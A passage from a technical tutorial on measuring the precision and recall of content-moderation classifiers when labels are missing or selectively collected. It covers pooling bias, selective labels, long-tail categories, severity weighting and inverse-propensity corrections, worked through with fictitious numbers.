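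The result didn't hold for every system. Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections*, examined a 2005 pool built from 50 sets of results for a collection of about a million news articles. One set came from a system that built its queries from articles judged relevant in an older collection. It added 2,750 documents to the pool, including about 405 relevant ones that no other system contributed. It scored 0.266, slightly above the median. If it had not contributed to the pool, the same results would have scored 0.202.

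Buckley and colleagues traced the problem to the words in the topic titles. Most systems ranked documents containing those words first, and in a large collection these documents filled the pool, so relevant documents that used other words rarely got in. A harm classifier can have the same problem if moderators mostly review messages that contain slurs. Another classifier that recognises polite threats would find harm that the labels don't include.

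Zobel's test can also miss a bias that all the systems share. If they all favour documents containing title words, each system finds few documents that the others miss, so deleting those documents changes little. Buckley and colleagues think this is why two collections of 25 million web pages looked better than they were. Five harm classifiers trained on the same labels would probably also agree because of a shared bias, so their agreement wouldn't show that the labels are complete.

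The share of pooled documents that were relevant was a more useful warning sign. It was about 5% in older collections where pooling seemed to work, and 17–23% in the three newer ones that worried Buckley and colleagues. When assessors still find many relevant documents near the bottom of the pool, there are probably more just outside it. Some pools are adequate, though. In one collection of 250,000 web pages, the researchers used the same unusual search method and found fewer than one overlooked document per query.

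### Selective labels

In both medicine and search, an earlier decision determines which labels exist. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) studied this in bail hearings. A court learns whether a defendant fails to return for trial only if the judge releases them. If an algorithm would release someone the judge jailed, no record shows whether the algorithm was right.

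"The Selective Labels Problem" proposes a partial way round missing labels, called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, so their outcomes are known, and has the algorithm pick people to jail from that group until its release rate matches a stricter judge's. Researchers can then compare how often the defendants released by the algorithm and by the stricter judge failed to return to court. The equivalent in moderation is testing a classifier that flags only a subset of what reviewers have already checked, so contraction can't evaluate a classifier that flags content they haven't checked.

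Selection can do more than hide errors, because human decision-makers often have information that the model lacks. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from an electrocardiogram whether a patient would need a stent or bypass, using only patients whose doctors had ordered an invasive heart test. The models' area under the ROC curve was 0.740–0.770 among tested patients but 0.381–0.478, which is worse than guessing, among untested patients.

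Schubert and colleagues' explanation is that doctors order the invasive test for a patient with a normal tracing only when something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Tested patients with normal tracings are therefore unusually ill, and a model can learn that a normal tracing is a sign of danger. The figures for untested patients use a substitute outcome, serious heart problems within 30 days, which probably explains some of the drop. The substitute is unlikely to explain all of the drop, because models trained on kinds of heart attack that do show up on a tracing kept an area under the curve of 0.680–0.709.

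The same thing could happen in moderation. A bland message such as "see you after school" reaches a reviewer only if someone who knows the context reports it. Bland messages in the review queue would therefore be harmful far more often than bland messages in general. A classifier that treated blandness as suspicious would score well on the queue but badly on other messages.

### Why a new classifier looks worse than the old one

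Suppose a platform wants to replace its self-harm classifier. Reviewers have checked every message the old classifier flagged and no others, and they labelled 500 as harmful. The new classifier flags 1,000 messages. The old classifier had flagged 600 of these, and 450 of those 600 are harmful. Nobody has checked the other 400, of which 200 are harmful.

| Classifier | True precision | True recall | Measured precision | Measured recall |
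|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| New | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

The new classifier has higher true precision and recall than the old one, but its measured precision and recall are both lower. The same labels give the two classifiers different values of $a$ and $b$. Every harmful message that the old classifier flagged has a label, so its $a$ is 1. For the new one, $a$ is only 0.69, because the 200 extra harmful messages it flagged have no labels. Those messages count as mistakes in measured precision and are left out of measured recall.

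Bluesky's labels would understate a new classifier's performance at least as much. Singh and colleagues annotated a random sample of posts and found 27 harmful ones, of which only six had a label. A classifier that flagged all 27 and nothing else would therefore have a measured precision of 22%. Seventeen of the 27 belonged to categories that moderators mostly label by hand, and none of those had a label. A classifier that flagged only those 17 would have a measured precision and recall of zero. Even allowing for the small sample, no plausible correction would make these scores fair.

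Missing labels could make even a modest change to the existing system look worse than it is. The researchers also looked for unlabelled images that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 harmful ones that Bluesky's automatic rules had missed. The image classifier had given 22 of these a relevant score of at least 0.55 but below the threshold for a flag. If Bluesky lowered its thresholds enough to catch them, an evaluation against its old labels would count all 22 as new false positives.

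An evaluator could report a range for precision instead of assuming that unchecked messages are harmless. The new classifier's precision lies between 0.45, if none of its 400 unchecked flags is harmful, and 0.85, if all of them are. Treating missing labels as "no" always gives the bottom of that range. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes the same situation in lending, where nobody knows whether applicants whom loan officers rejected would have repaid. The uncertainty about a new system grows with the number of rejected applicants it would accept.

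Ranges are much less helpful for recall, because any of the 998,600 messages that neither classifier flagged could in principle be harmful. In *Model Evaluation in the Dark*, Dervovic and Cashmore (2025) calculated best-case and worst-case values for several measures, including precision and recall. They found the ranges too wide to be useful even with 10–30% of labels missing, and harm data usually lack far more labels than that.

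Comparing the two classifiers is easier than measuring either one's recall. Checking the 400 new flags would show that the new classifier caught 650 harmful messages and the old one 500. Both recalls have the same unknown denominator, the total number of harmful messages, so the new classifier's recall is 1.3 times the old one's whatever that total is. The platform could choose between them after checking those 400 flags, though it still wouldn't know about the 300 harmful messages that both missed.

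## Why rare categories and missing labels are separate problems

A category can have few labels because the harm is rare or because people seldom label it, and these causes need different remedies. Collecting more messages yields more examples of a rare harm, but it doesn't fix missing labels, because the new messages lack labels at the same rate as the old ones. Researchers in extreme multi-label classification have nevertheless often used a single weight to deal with both problems.

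### The long tail

In a collection with many categories, a few are usually very common and a great many have only a handful of examples. Researchers call this pattern a long tail, and the rare categories are tail categories. Schultheis and colleagues measure it in three ways:

- The imbalance ratio of a category is the number of examples outside it for each one inside. In the running example it is 99 for harassment and 19,999 for trafficking.
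- The ratio between categories is the size of the largest divided by the size of the smallest. Harassment has 10,000 messages and trafficking has 50, so the ratio is 200.
- The 80% share is the smallest share of categories that together hold 80% of the positive labels. Harassment alone holds 90%, so the share is one category in three.

They give these figures for two collections of Amazon products:

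| Dataset | Categories | Imbalance ratio of the largest category | Ratio between categories | 80% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmazonCat-13K | 13,330 | 3.3 | 355,000 | 4.8% |
| Amazon-670K | 670,091 | 268 | 1,830 | 54.3% |

In AmazonCat-13K, about 640 categories hold 80% of the labels. In Amazon-670K, nearly every category has very few examples, so category sizes are much less uneven than in AmazonCat-13K.

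All these figures come from observed labels, so a low count could reflect rarity, poor labelling or both. Jain and colleagues counted 246,201 Wikipedia categories with fewer than five articles each, but some of those categories probably contain many more articles that editors never tagged. Which categories count as "tail" also depends on the dataset. *Med-AR* (2026) sorts chest X-ray findings into common, medium and tail by their number of labelled training examples, and notes that tail findings in two datasets need not be equally rare.

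### Rare, badly labelled, or both

Suppose a platform carries a million messages a week, including these four kinds of harm. The numbers are fictitious.

| | Most examples labelled | Few examples labelled |
|---|---|---|
| **Common** | Sexual spam: 10,000 messages, 9,500 labels | Bullying in private groups: 10,000 messages, 50 labels |
| **Rare** | Bomb threats: 50 messages, 50 labels | Recruitment for trafficking: 50 messages, 2 labels |

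Bullying and bomb threats each get 50 labels a week, so they look equally rare in the data. After ten weeks, the platform would have 500 bomb threats, all labelled. If the classifier catches half of them, the standard error of its measured recall would fall from 7 percentage points to 2. The platform would also have 100,000 cases of bullying, but only 500 would be labelled. If moderators had found all 500 by reviewing messages the classifier flagged, its measured recall for bullying would be 100% after both one week and ten.

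Rarity and poor labelling often go together. *On the Necessity of World Knowledge for Mitigating Missing Labels* (Prakash, Saini and colleagues, 2024) describes how this happens in search engines, where the labels are users' clicks. People can't click on a document that the engine doesn't show them, which makes clicks on rarely needed documents even scarcer. Test sets built from the same clicks have the same gaps. Similarly, a harm classifier trained on few examples of trafficking will send few to reviewers, who will then label few. But rare harms aren't always poorly labelled, nor common ones well labelled. People usually report bomb threats, which are rare, and they often don't report bullying in a private group even when it is common.

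### What rarity does when no labels are missing

Even with complete labels, high precision is harder to achieve for a rare harm. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), on detecting a heart condition, makes this point about data with 471 negatives for every positive. A classifier that catches 80% of positives and wrongly flags 1% of negatives would have a precision of 99% on a balanced test set, 15% at 471 to 1, and 0.4% at the ratio for trafficking in the running example. Rarity increases the effect of errors on precision, but a perfect classifier would still have a precision of 100%.

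Rarity also makes measured recall noisy, because with only five positives, each one changes the result by 20 percentage points. If true recall is 50%, there is a 19% chance of measuring 80% or more and the same chance of measuring 20% or less. A platform that tested its classifier on five new positives every month could see measured recall rise from 20% to 80% without any change in the classifier.

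Recall is undefined for a category with no positives in the test set. *Curiosity Meets Cooperation* (2025) leaves categories with no test examples out of one of its averages, which is reasonable but can make a classifier look better than it is. If the running example's test set contained no trafficking examples, average recall over the remaining categories would be 0.65 instead of 0.50.

A classifier also has less to learn from when a category is rare. Du and Wu (2023), in *No One Left Behind*, compared methods for recognising 100 types of object in photographs. The training set had far more images of some types than of others, but the test set had equal numbers of each. Nobody had removed any labels. Across five methods, average recall ranged from 42% to 51%, while recall for the worst type was 2–5%.

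However, the classifier didn't always do worst on the types with the fewest training images, so label counts are a poor guide to its weakest category. Schultheis and colleagues point out that a classifier can learn a category from few examples if they are concentrated in a small region of the data. Bomb threats may therefore be easier to recognise than bullying that depends on an old private joke.

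### What each average hides

Micro-averaging is another name for pooling. If the platform in the running example switched off trafficking detection, micro recall would fall only from 0.770 to 0.769. Micro precision would rise from 0.771 to 0.773, because the classifier is usually wrong when it flags trafficking. Macro recall would fall from 0.50 to 0.43.

Schultheis, Kotłowski and colleagues ran a similar experiment on AmazonCat-13K in *Generalized test utilities for long-tail performance in extreme multi-label classification* (2023). They trained one classifier on all the categories and another on only the 1,000 most common, and had each predict three categories per product. Dropping more than 90% of the categories reduced precision from 78.5% to 76.4% but cut macro recall from 11.1% to 2.7%.

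The macro F-measure combines precision and recall within each category and then averages over the $m$ categories. In its usual form, macro-F1, it is

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{2\,TP_j}{2\,TP_j + FP_j + FN_j}.$$

In the running example, macro-F1 is the mean of 0.80, 0.50 and 0.22, or 0.51. Macro-F1 can expose a classifier that handles only the common categories. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a method that always put Reuters news stories in the most common category, company earnings, and had a micro-F1 of 41.6 and a macro-F1 of 10.9. But macro-F1 doesn't show which category is failing, and a gain in one category can hide a loss in another. If the F1 for trafficking fell to zero and the F1 for self-harm rose to 0.72, macro-F1 would stay the same.

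Macro recall on its own is easy to game, because a classifier that flags everything scores 100%. *Consistent algorithms for multi-label classification with macro-at-k metrics* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by requiring the classifier to assign a fixed number of categories to every item. That rule suits a shop with five recommendation slots, but not a harm classifier, because most messages belong in no harm category. A limit on the total number of flags, based on how many messages moderators can review, would serve the same purpose.

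Coverage is the share of categories in which the classifier makes at least one correct prediction. It identifies categories that the classifier never gets right, but further correct predictions in a category don't change it. In the running example, coverage is 100%, although the classifier misses 40 of the 50 trafficking messages. In the 2023 experiments, choosing predictions to maximise coverage raised it from 33% to 83% on AmazonCat-13K, but precision fell from 83% to 4%.

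Worst-category recall, which is 0.2 in the running example, does not reflect improvements in the other categories. It is also biased downwards when test sets are small, because the lowest of many noisy measurements is often low by chance. For example, if a classifier has a true recall of 0.8 in each of 13 categories and the test set has five examples of each, there is a 54% chance that the worst measured recall will be 0.4 or lower.

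Du and Wu prefer the harmonic mean of the categories' recalls, which is low whenever any one recall is very low. For recalls of 0.01 and 0.99, the harmonic mean is 0.02, while the ordinary mean is 0.5. In the running example, the harmonic mean is 0.36. None of these measures replaces a table of results for every category, with the number of positives beside each. Quoting only the best category is the least informative choice, as the abstract of *Case as Judge* does when it gives precision and recall of "up to" 86.8% and 90.1%.

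### Whether one weight can do both jobs

Jain and colleagues proposed dividing the credit for each correct prediction by the category's propensity, to make up for missing labels. They estimated propensity from each category's number of labels, so categories with fewer labels get larger weights. Designers of recommendation systems already gave rare items extra weight by rule of thumb, because an obscure suggestion can be more useful than a popular one. For example, "Epic poems in Italian" describes the *Divine Comedy* better than "Poems" does. Jain and colleagues argued that their weights justified this practice theoretically.

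They also found that an algorithm built on these weights increased the click-through rate of adverts on Bing by more than 5% over the existing system, partly by showing adverts that nobody had clicked on before. This suggests that rewarding rare items is useful in advertising, but it doesn't show that the weights correctly estimate how many labels are missing. The algorithm also had other features designed for rare categories, which may have contributed to the increase.

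In their 2022 reply, Schultheis and colleagues called missing labels and rare categories "rather orthogonal problems". Correcting for missing labels is a way to estimate the precision that complete labels would give, whereas rewarding rare categories changes what the evaluator is measuring, because some correct predictions then count for more than others. Schultheis and colleagues accept that tail categories may deserve extra weight, but argue that the right amount depends on the application and isn't directly connected to propensity.

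The harm examples support Schultheis and colleagues. The default settings that Jain and colleagues recommend give any category with 50 labels in a million messages a weight of about 3.4, so bullying and bomb threats get the same weight. That is wrong for making up for missing labels, which requires counting each bullying label 200 times and each bomb threat label once. It is also wrong for reflecting how serious the harm is, because a bomb threat should probably count for more than an instance of bullying.

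Some researchers still use one weight for both problems. *A Simple but Effective Closed-form Solution for Extreme Multi-label Learning* (2025) uses the inverse propensity on the grounds that it reduces the bias from missing labels and helps predict rare categories.

Kähler, Konermann and colleagues (2026) are clearer about why they used the 2016 formula. In *Does generative AI supersede supervised XMLC?*, they tested ways of assigning subject headings to books at the German National Library. Experts had completed the headings for all 4,651 test books, so few labels should have been missing. The researchers used the formula only to make rare subjects count for more, because people searching for specialised literature care most about those.

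The weights changed which method came first. With the first 30,000 characters of each book as input, a conventional classifier had the best unweighted F1, at 0.398 against 0.364 for a group of language models. With the weights, the language models led by 0.362 to 0.339. Librarians who rated the usefulness of suggestions also preferred the language models. But they preferred them even when the input was only book titles, where the conventional classifier still had the higher weighted F1, so their ratings only partly support this choice of weights.

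Schultheis and colleagues (2023) recommend judging performance on rare categories by macro-averages rather than propensity weights. When they dropped more than 90% of the categories, propensity-weighted precision fell by only 8%, while macro recall fell by 76%. Macro-averages may better reveal neglected categories, but they don't correct for missing labels.

### Weighting by severity

Using a macro-average also means making a judgement about importance. In the running example, missing one trafficking message lowers macro recall as much as missing 200 harassing ones, only because harassment is 200 times as common. If the number of trafficking messages doubled, missing one would lower macro recall half as much. This weighting has no moral basis, and a trivial breach of the rules would get the same extra weight as trafficking if it were equally rare.

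For harm, it makes more sense to choose weights by severity. If $v_j$ is the weight for one message in category $j$, then

$$\text{severity-weighted recall} = \frac{\sum_j v_j\,TP_j}{\sum_j v_j\,(TP_j + FN_j)}.$$

Suppose the platform gives harassment a weight of 1, encouragement of self-harm 10 and trafficking 100. Severity-weighted recall is then 14,000 divided by 25,000, or 0.56. If labels are missing, an evaluator can weight each labelled message by its severity weight divided by its propensity. The platform sets the severity weight as a matter of policy, but the evaluator has to estimate the propensity, which depends on how messages are labelled. If the two are kept separate, better labelling reduces the correction for missing labels without lowering the severity weight for trafficking.

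A company could choose severity weights that flatter its classifier. For example, raising the weight for trafficking from 100 to 1,000 would reduce the score from 0.56 to 0.33. The company should set its weights before testing and publish the results for each category as well. Views of severity also change. *Case as Judge* sorted 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu into four levels of risk, and 10,000 of them got a different label after a policy change. A platform that revised its weights or risk levels would have to rescore its earlier tests before it could tell whether its classifier had improved.

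## Correcting for missing labels by weighting with propensities

If one in five harmful messages gets a label, an evaluator can count each label five times, once for itself and four times for similar messages that nobody labelled. This is called inverse-propensity weighting. With the right propensities, it removes, on average, the error in measured precision. It doesn't correct recall within a category unless the evaluator knows how propensities differ between flagged and unflagged messages, and the results can be very noisy when propensities are low.

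### Why the weights work

Let $p$ be a message's propensity, $P(\tilde{y} = 1 \mid y = 1)$. The evaluator replaces the observed label $\tilde{y}$ with $\tilde{y}/p$. A harmful message with a propensity of 0.2 then counts as 5 with probability 0.2 and as 0 with probability 0.8, which averages to 1. A harmless message always counts as 0, because of the one-sided error assumption. More formally,

$$P(\tilde{y} = 1) = p \times P(y = 1) + 0 \times P(y = 0), \qquad \text{so} \qquad E\!\left[\frac{\tilde{y}}{p}\right] = P(y = 1).$$

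The weighted label equals the true label on average, although it is usually wrong for any one message. *Unbiased Loss Functions for Extreme Classification With Missing Labels* (Schultheis, Qaraei and colleagues, 2020) extends this argument to any error measure that adds up a separate score for each category.

Survey statisticians call this kind of weighted sum a Horvitz–Thompson estimator. *Counterfactual Reciprocal Recommender Systems for User-to-User Matching* (2025) states that it is right on average if the propensities are correct and all above zero. The second condition fails for harm that nobody would ever report. Suppose 100 of the 500 harmful messages flagged for self-harm are in private groups where the propensity is zero, and the other 400 have a propensity of 0.2. About 80 get labels, and counting each label five times gives an estimate of about 400 harmful messages instead of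 500. Prakash and colleagues make a related point about search data: weighting can't recover knowledge that is completely absent from the labels, and scores based on weighted labels have the same limitation.

When both conditions hold, the method can work very well. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) took a complete, partly synthetic table of film ratings and hid about 95% of it, using probabilities they had set. They then compared two sets of predictions, whose true average errors were 0.026 and 0.102. Estimates from the visible ratings alone were 0.173 and 0.011, which ranked the worse set first. Averaged over 50 trials, the weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places. However, Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities exactly, which is rarely true of evaluators of harm classifiers.

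### Propensity-scored precision

Jain and colleagues applied the weights to precision at $k$. Extreme classifiers usually assign a fixed number of categories, $k$, to every item, and precision at $k$ is the share of those categories that are right. The propensity-scored version is

$$\text{PSP@}k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k}\frac{\tilde{y}_j}{p_j},$$

where $p_j$ is the propensity for category $j$ and the sum covers the $k$ categories with the highest scores. The evaluator then averages over all items. Suppose a classifier proposes "Epic poems in Italian", "Dante Alighieri" and "Baseball" for the *Divine Comedy*. Two of the three are right, but editors recorded only the first, so measured precision is 1/3. If the propensity for "Epic poems in Italian" is 0.5, that label counts double and the corrected figure is 2/3.

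A harm classifier with a threshold has no fixed $k$, so the equivalent is to take one category at a time and average over its flags:

$$\text{corrected precision} = \frac{1}{TP + FP}\sum_{i \,\in\, \text{flagged}}\frac{\tilde{y}_i}{p_i}.$$

If every message in the category has the same propensity $p$, this is measured precision divided by $p$. The table applies it to the running example, with propensities of 0.5 for harassment, 0.2 for self-harm and 0.1 for trafficking. The label counts are averages.

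| Category | Propensity | Labelled and flagged | Labelled and unflagged | Measured precision | Corrected precision | Recall, measured or corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.5 | 4,000 | 1,000 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Encouragement of self-harm | 0.2 | 100 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Recruitment for trafficking | 0.1 | 1 | 4 | 0.025 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

The correction raises estimated precision for self-harm from 0.10 to 0.50, and estimated pooled precision from 0.37 to 0.77. Both corrected estimates match the true values.

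### What the theorem assumes

Jain and colleagues prove that the weighted score has the same expected value that the ordinary score would have with complete labels. This holds if errors are one-sided, the propensities are correct, and the measure adds up contributions from the categories an item belongs to. Labels do not have to go missing independently of one another.

The theorem also applies to "any fixed" prediction. Jain and colleagues' proof treats the classifier's output as a constant, so only the labels vary. Schultheis and colleagues objected in 2022 that this leaves it unclear how the propensities may depend on an item's content. In their example, editors are unlikely to forget the category "Italy" for an article with "Italy" in the title, but may well forget it for an article about Italy with a title that doesn't mention the country. A classifier presumably finds the first article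 easier too. If so, the labels are most complete where the classifier's predictions are correct, and an average propensity for "Italy" is too low for those predictions.

The earlier self-harm example shows how much this matters. When moderators labelled 90% of the harm that the classifier flagged and 5% of the harm it missed, the average propensity was 0.475. Dividing the measured precision of 0.45 by this average gives 0.95, which is much further from the true figure of 0.50 than the uncorrected measurement was. When moderators labelled mostly what the classifier missed, the average propensity was 0.2 and the corrected precision is 0.25, which is also wrong. These errors occur even though both averages are exactly right for the category.

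Jain and colleagues define a separate propensity for every pair of item and category, and the theorem is sound if the evaluator knows them all. But their practical method gives every item in a category the same propensity, as Schultheis and Babbar note.

### Why recall within a category doesn't change

Let $L_F$ be the number of labelled messages that the classifier flagged and $L_U$ the number that it didn't. If they all have the same propensity, then

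$$\text{corrected recall} = \frac{L_F/p}{L_F/p + L_U/p} = \frac{L_F}{L_F + L_U} = \text{measured recall}.$$

Weighting every example in a category by the same propensity doesn't change the category's estimated recall, because the propensity cancels. This is harmless if labelling doesn't depend on the classifier. But if moderators label mostly content that the classifier flagged, the estimated recall for self-harm stays at 0.95 when it should be 0.50.

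Weighting does change pooled recall, because the categories have different propensities. In the running example, pooled recall falls from 0.788 to its true value of 0.770. Harassment has the most complete labels, so it makes up too large a share of the labelled harm. Because it also has the highest recall, this inflates pooled recall until the weights correct for it. Macro recall is 0.50 with or without weights.

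Separate propensities for flagged and unflagged messages would correct recall within a category. Dividing 450 labels by 0.9 and 25 labels by 0.05 gives 500 flagged and 500 unflagged harmful messages, so recall is 0.50. But unless the evaluator set the chance of labelling in advance, finding the 0.05 requires knowing how many harmful messages the classifier missed, and an evaluator who knew that could calculate recall without weights.

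### What happens when the propensities are wrong

If the true propensity is $p$ and the evaluator assumes $\hat{p}$, corrected precision is off by a factor of $p/\hat{p}$. Halving the assumed propensity doubles the estimate. In the running example, that would put precision at 1.0 for self-harm, 0.5 for trafficking and 1.6 for harassment. Only the harassment figure is impossible, so an evaluator could easily believe the other two. Collecting more labels doesn't reduce this bias. *On the Fairness of Randomized Trials for Recommendation with Heterogeneous Demographics* (2020) gives a general formula, credited to Schnabel and colleagues, for the bias.

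Underestimating a propensity also causes a larger error than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true propensity is 0.2, assuming 0.1 doubles the estimate, while assuming 0.3 reduces it by a third.

Impossible figures occur in practice. Schultheis and colleagues used the propensities recommended by Jain and colleagues to calculate propensity-scored precision for PfastreXML, the algorithm Jain's team had built. For the highest-scored category, it was 197% on a Wikipedia dataset and 326% on Amazon-670K. An average over a few items can exceed 100% by chance, but an average over more than 100,000 test items should not, so the propensities were almost certainly wrong.

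Jain and colleagues had noticed that scores could exceed 100%, so they divided each score by the highest score that any set of predictions could have achieved on the same labels. This turns 197% and 326% into 31% and 30%. The division doesn't change which classifier ranks first. But as Schultheis and colleagues point out, the result no longer estimates precision, and it hides the evidence that the propensities are wrong.

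For a harm classifier, the division would be misleading. In a single category with fewer labels than flags, the highest possible score comes from flagging every labelled message. Dividing by that score cancels the propensity and leaves measured recall. The self-harm classifier whose labels come mostly from flagged content would get a "precision" of 0.95.

Wrong propensities can also make the worse classifier score higher without producing any suspicious numbers. Schultheis and colleagues took part of AmazonCat-13K, treated its labels as complete and deleted some of them according to a known formula. They trained one classifier with the correct propensities and another with propensities from a different formula. The true precision of their top predictions was 82.8% for the first classifier and 67.3% for the second. Weighting the remaining test labels by the correct propensities gave close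 estimates of 82.2% and 64.0%. Weighting them by the wrong propensities gave 44.3% and 44.9%, so the worse classifier scored slightly higher.

### The price in variance

Even with correct propensities, a corrected figure can be too noisy to use. The classifier flags 40 messages for trafficking, of which 10 are harmful, and each of those 10 has a 10% chance of a label. The evaluator therefore expects one labelled true positive, and each one adds 10/40, or 0.25, to corrected precision. If labels arrive independently, the possible results are:

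| Labelled true positives | Probability | Corrected precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 0 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 3 or more | 7% | 0.75 or more |

The average is 0.25, as it should be, but the standard deviation is about 0.24. In general it is

$$\frac{1}{TP + FP}\sqrt{\frac{TP\,(1 - p)}{p}},$$

which gives 0.045 for self-harm and 0.009 for harassment. The platform would need about 23 weeks of data to bring the figure for trafficking down to 0.05, and by then the recruiters may have changed how they write.

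Labels that arrive in groups make this worse. Suppose all ten messages come from one conversation, and a moderator either reviews the whole conversation or never sees it. Each message still has a 10% chance of a label, so the estimate is right on average. But corrected precision is 0 in nine weeks out of ten and 2.5 in the tenth, with a standard deviation of 0.75.

*Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (2016) gives the rough rule that the variance grows with the range of the weights. Jain and colleagues prove a bound on the error that is proportional to the largest weight divided by the square root of the number of items. Under that bound, if the largest weight is ten times higher, an evaluator needs a hundred times as many messages for the same guarantee.

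### Recall for a single message

Recall per example is the share of a message's true categories that the classifier finds. If a message both harasses and threatens someone and the classifier flags it only for harassment, recall for that message is 0.5. A platform might care about this if different teams handle harassment and threats.

This kind of recall is harder to correct than precision because its denominator is the number of categories the message really belongs to, which is unknown. Jain and colleagues give a formula for cases where the total is available from another source. For example, software can count the faces in a photograph even if nobody has tagged them with names, but no such count exists for harm.

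Schultheis and Babbar found an estimator that doesn't need the total, as long as labels go missing independently and the evaluator knows the propensities. It combines the recall that the classifier would have for every possible subset of the message's observed labels. For the message above, with a propensity of 1/3 for each category, it gives these values:

| Observed labels | Probability | Estimated recall |
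|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4/9 | 0 |
| Threat only | 2/9 | 0 |
| Harassment only | 2/9 | 3 |
| Both | 1/9 | −1.5 |

The average is 2/3 − 1/6 = 1/2, which is correct. The individual values look absurd, but they follow from requiring the estimate to be right on average. If a message belonged only to harassment, its true recall would be 1 and its label would appear a third of the time, so a lone harassment label must count as 3. A message that belongs to both categories will also show a lone harassment label two times in nine. To bring that message's average down to 0.5, the value for both labels must be −1.5. Schultheis and Babbar prove in general that no other estimator is right on average for every possible set of true labels, so any less noisy estimator must have some bias. Here the standard deviation is 1.4, for a quantity that can only lie between 0 and 1.

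Independence is a strong assumption for moderation, because a moderator who opens a message often marks all its categories at once. If the two labels in the example always appear together, the estimator gives −1.5 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, for an average of −0.5. Schultheis and colleagues show that knowing each category's propensity isn't enough to correct measures of this kind without an assumption about how labels go missing together.

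Schultheis and Babbar also propose a simpler formula whose average is never below the true recall. It divides each correct prediction's weighted label by one plus the weighted labels for the message's other categories. In the example, a lone harassment label still counts as 3, but both labels together count as 0.75. The result is never negative, but it averages 0.75 when the true recall is 0.5.

The researchers compared the methods in a simulation with 10,000 examples and 100 categories, where each example had a 10% chance of belonging to each category. The classifier predicted one correct category per example. They then deleted labels at random, giving every label the same propensity. At medium propensities, the unbiased estimator was more accurate than uncorrected recall and had little noise. Below a propensity of about 0.4, the unbiased estimator was too noisy to use, the upper bound was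 far too high, and uncorrected recall was closest to the truth.

The cut-off of 0.4 may not apply to harm classifiers. The simulated examples belonged to ten categories on average, and the estimator multiplies the weights of all the observed labels. Most harmful messages belong to one or two categories, so the noise should grow more slowly as propensities fall. But the method often failed on real datasets. Schultheis and Babbar got no meaningful result for three of them, including Amazon-670K. For AmazonCat-13K, they first had to discard the most extreme 0.05% of examples, which introduces its own bias.

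### Clipping and self-normalised weights

Because unbiased estimates can be so noisy, evaluators often accept some bias to reduce variance. The simplest way is clipping, which sets a maximum weight. With a maximum of 5, each trafficking label counts as 5 instead of 10. Corrected precision then averages 0.125, half the true value, but its standard deviation also halves, to 0.12. For a single week of data, clipping reduces the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) from 0.24 to 0.17. With three weeks of data, the unclipped estimate is already slightly better, because averaging reduces noise but not bias.

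Clipping weights at 5 is the same as treating any propensity below 0.2 as 0.2. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) therefore uses one derivation for the bias from wrong propensities and the bias from clipping. In the running example, all the bias from clipping comes from trafficking, because the weights for harassment and self-harm are already 5 or less. An evaluator who clips should report the maximum weight and which categories it affects.

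*Offline Evaluation of Reward-Optimizing Recommender Systems* (2022) describes a case in which weighting by a propensity of 0.01 gives an estimated click rate of 10,000%. Clipping brings the estimate into the possible range, but whether the new system appears to beat the old one depends on the maximum weight the evaluator picked.

Self-normalised weighting divides by the sum of the weights instead of the known number of items. If chance produces too many heavily weighted labels, the numerator and denominator both rise, and some of the error cancels. The estimate has a small bias that disappears as the data grow. *Triply Robust Off-Policy Evaluation* (2019) reports that self-normalising tends to be more accurate when most of the noise comes from the weights. In Schnabel and colleagues' experiments, it cut the standard deviation of the estimated error from 0.031 to 0.012 for one set of film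 predictions, but raised the standard deviation of a ranking score from 0.41 to 0.58 for another.

Self-normalising precision requires reviewers to record the harmless messages they checked as well as the harmful ones. If the only labels are "harmful", the numerator and denominator are both the total weight of labelled, flagged messages, so precision is always 1. Weighted recall is already self-normalised, because it divides the weight of flagged messages labelled harmful by the weight of all messages labelled harmful. It therefore stays between 0 and 1 even when the propensities are badly wrong, so a plausible recall figure is no evidence that they are right.

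## Where propensities come from and when they cannot be known

Suppose a classifier flags 1,000 of a week's million messages for encouraging self-harm. The records contain 200 self-harm labels, half on flagged messages and half on unflagged ones. Two very different weeks could produce these records:

| | Week A | Week B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 1,000 | 250 |
| Propensity | 0.2 | 0.8 |
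| Labels on flagged messages | 100 | 100 |
| Labels on unflagged messages | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged and harmful | 500 | 125 |
| True precision | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| True recall | 0.50 | 0.50 |

An evaluator who has only the labels can't tell the two weeks apart, although precision is four times as high in week A. Statisticians call this an identification problem, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind wouldn't reveal which answer is right. More messages would improve the estimate of the labelled share, but that share is prevalence multiplied by propensity, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. The 200 labels are consistent with 200 harmful messages and a propensity of 1, or with all one million messages being harmful and a propensity of 0.0002.

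Recall is the same in both weeks only because flagged and unflagged harm have the same propensity. If their propensities could differ, recall would be unknown too.

Propensities must therefore come from something other than the labels. Research on positive-unlabelled data, where the only labelled examples are some of the positives, mostly gets them from assumptions. Bekker and Davis (2018) survey these assumptions in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, and each can be compared with how platforms label harm.

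### Labels chosen completely at random

The simplest assumption is that every harmful message has the same propensity $p$, whatever it says and wherever it appears. Bekker and Davis attribute it to Elkan and Noto's *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). If $x$ stands for everything recorded about a message, then

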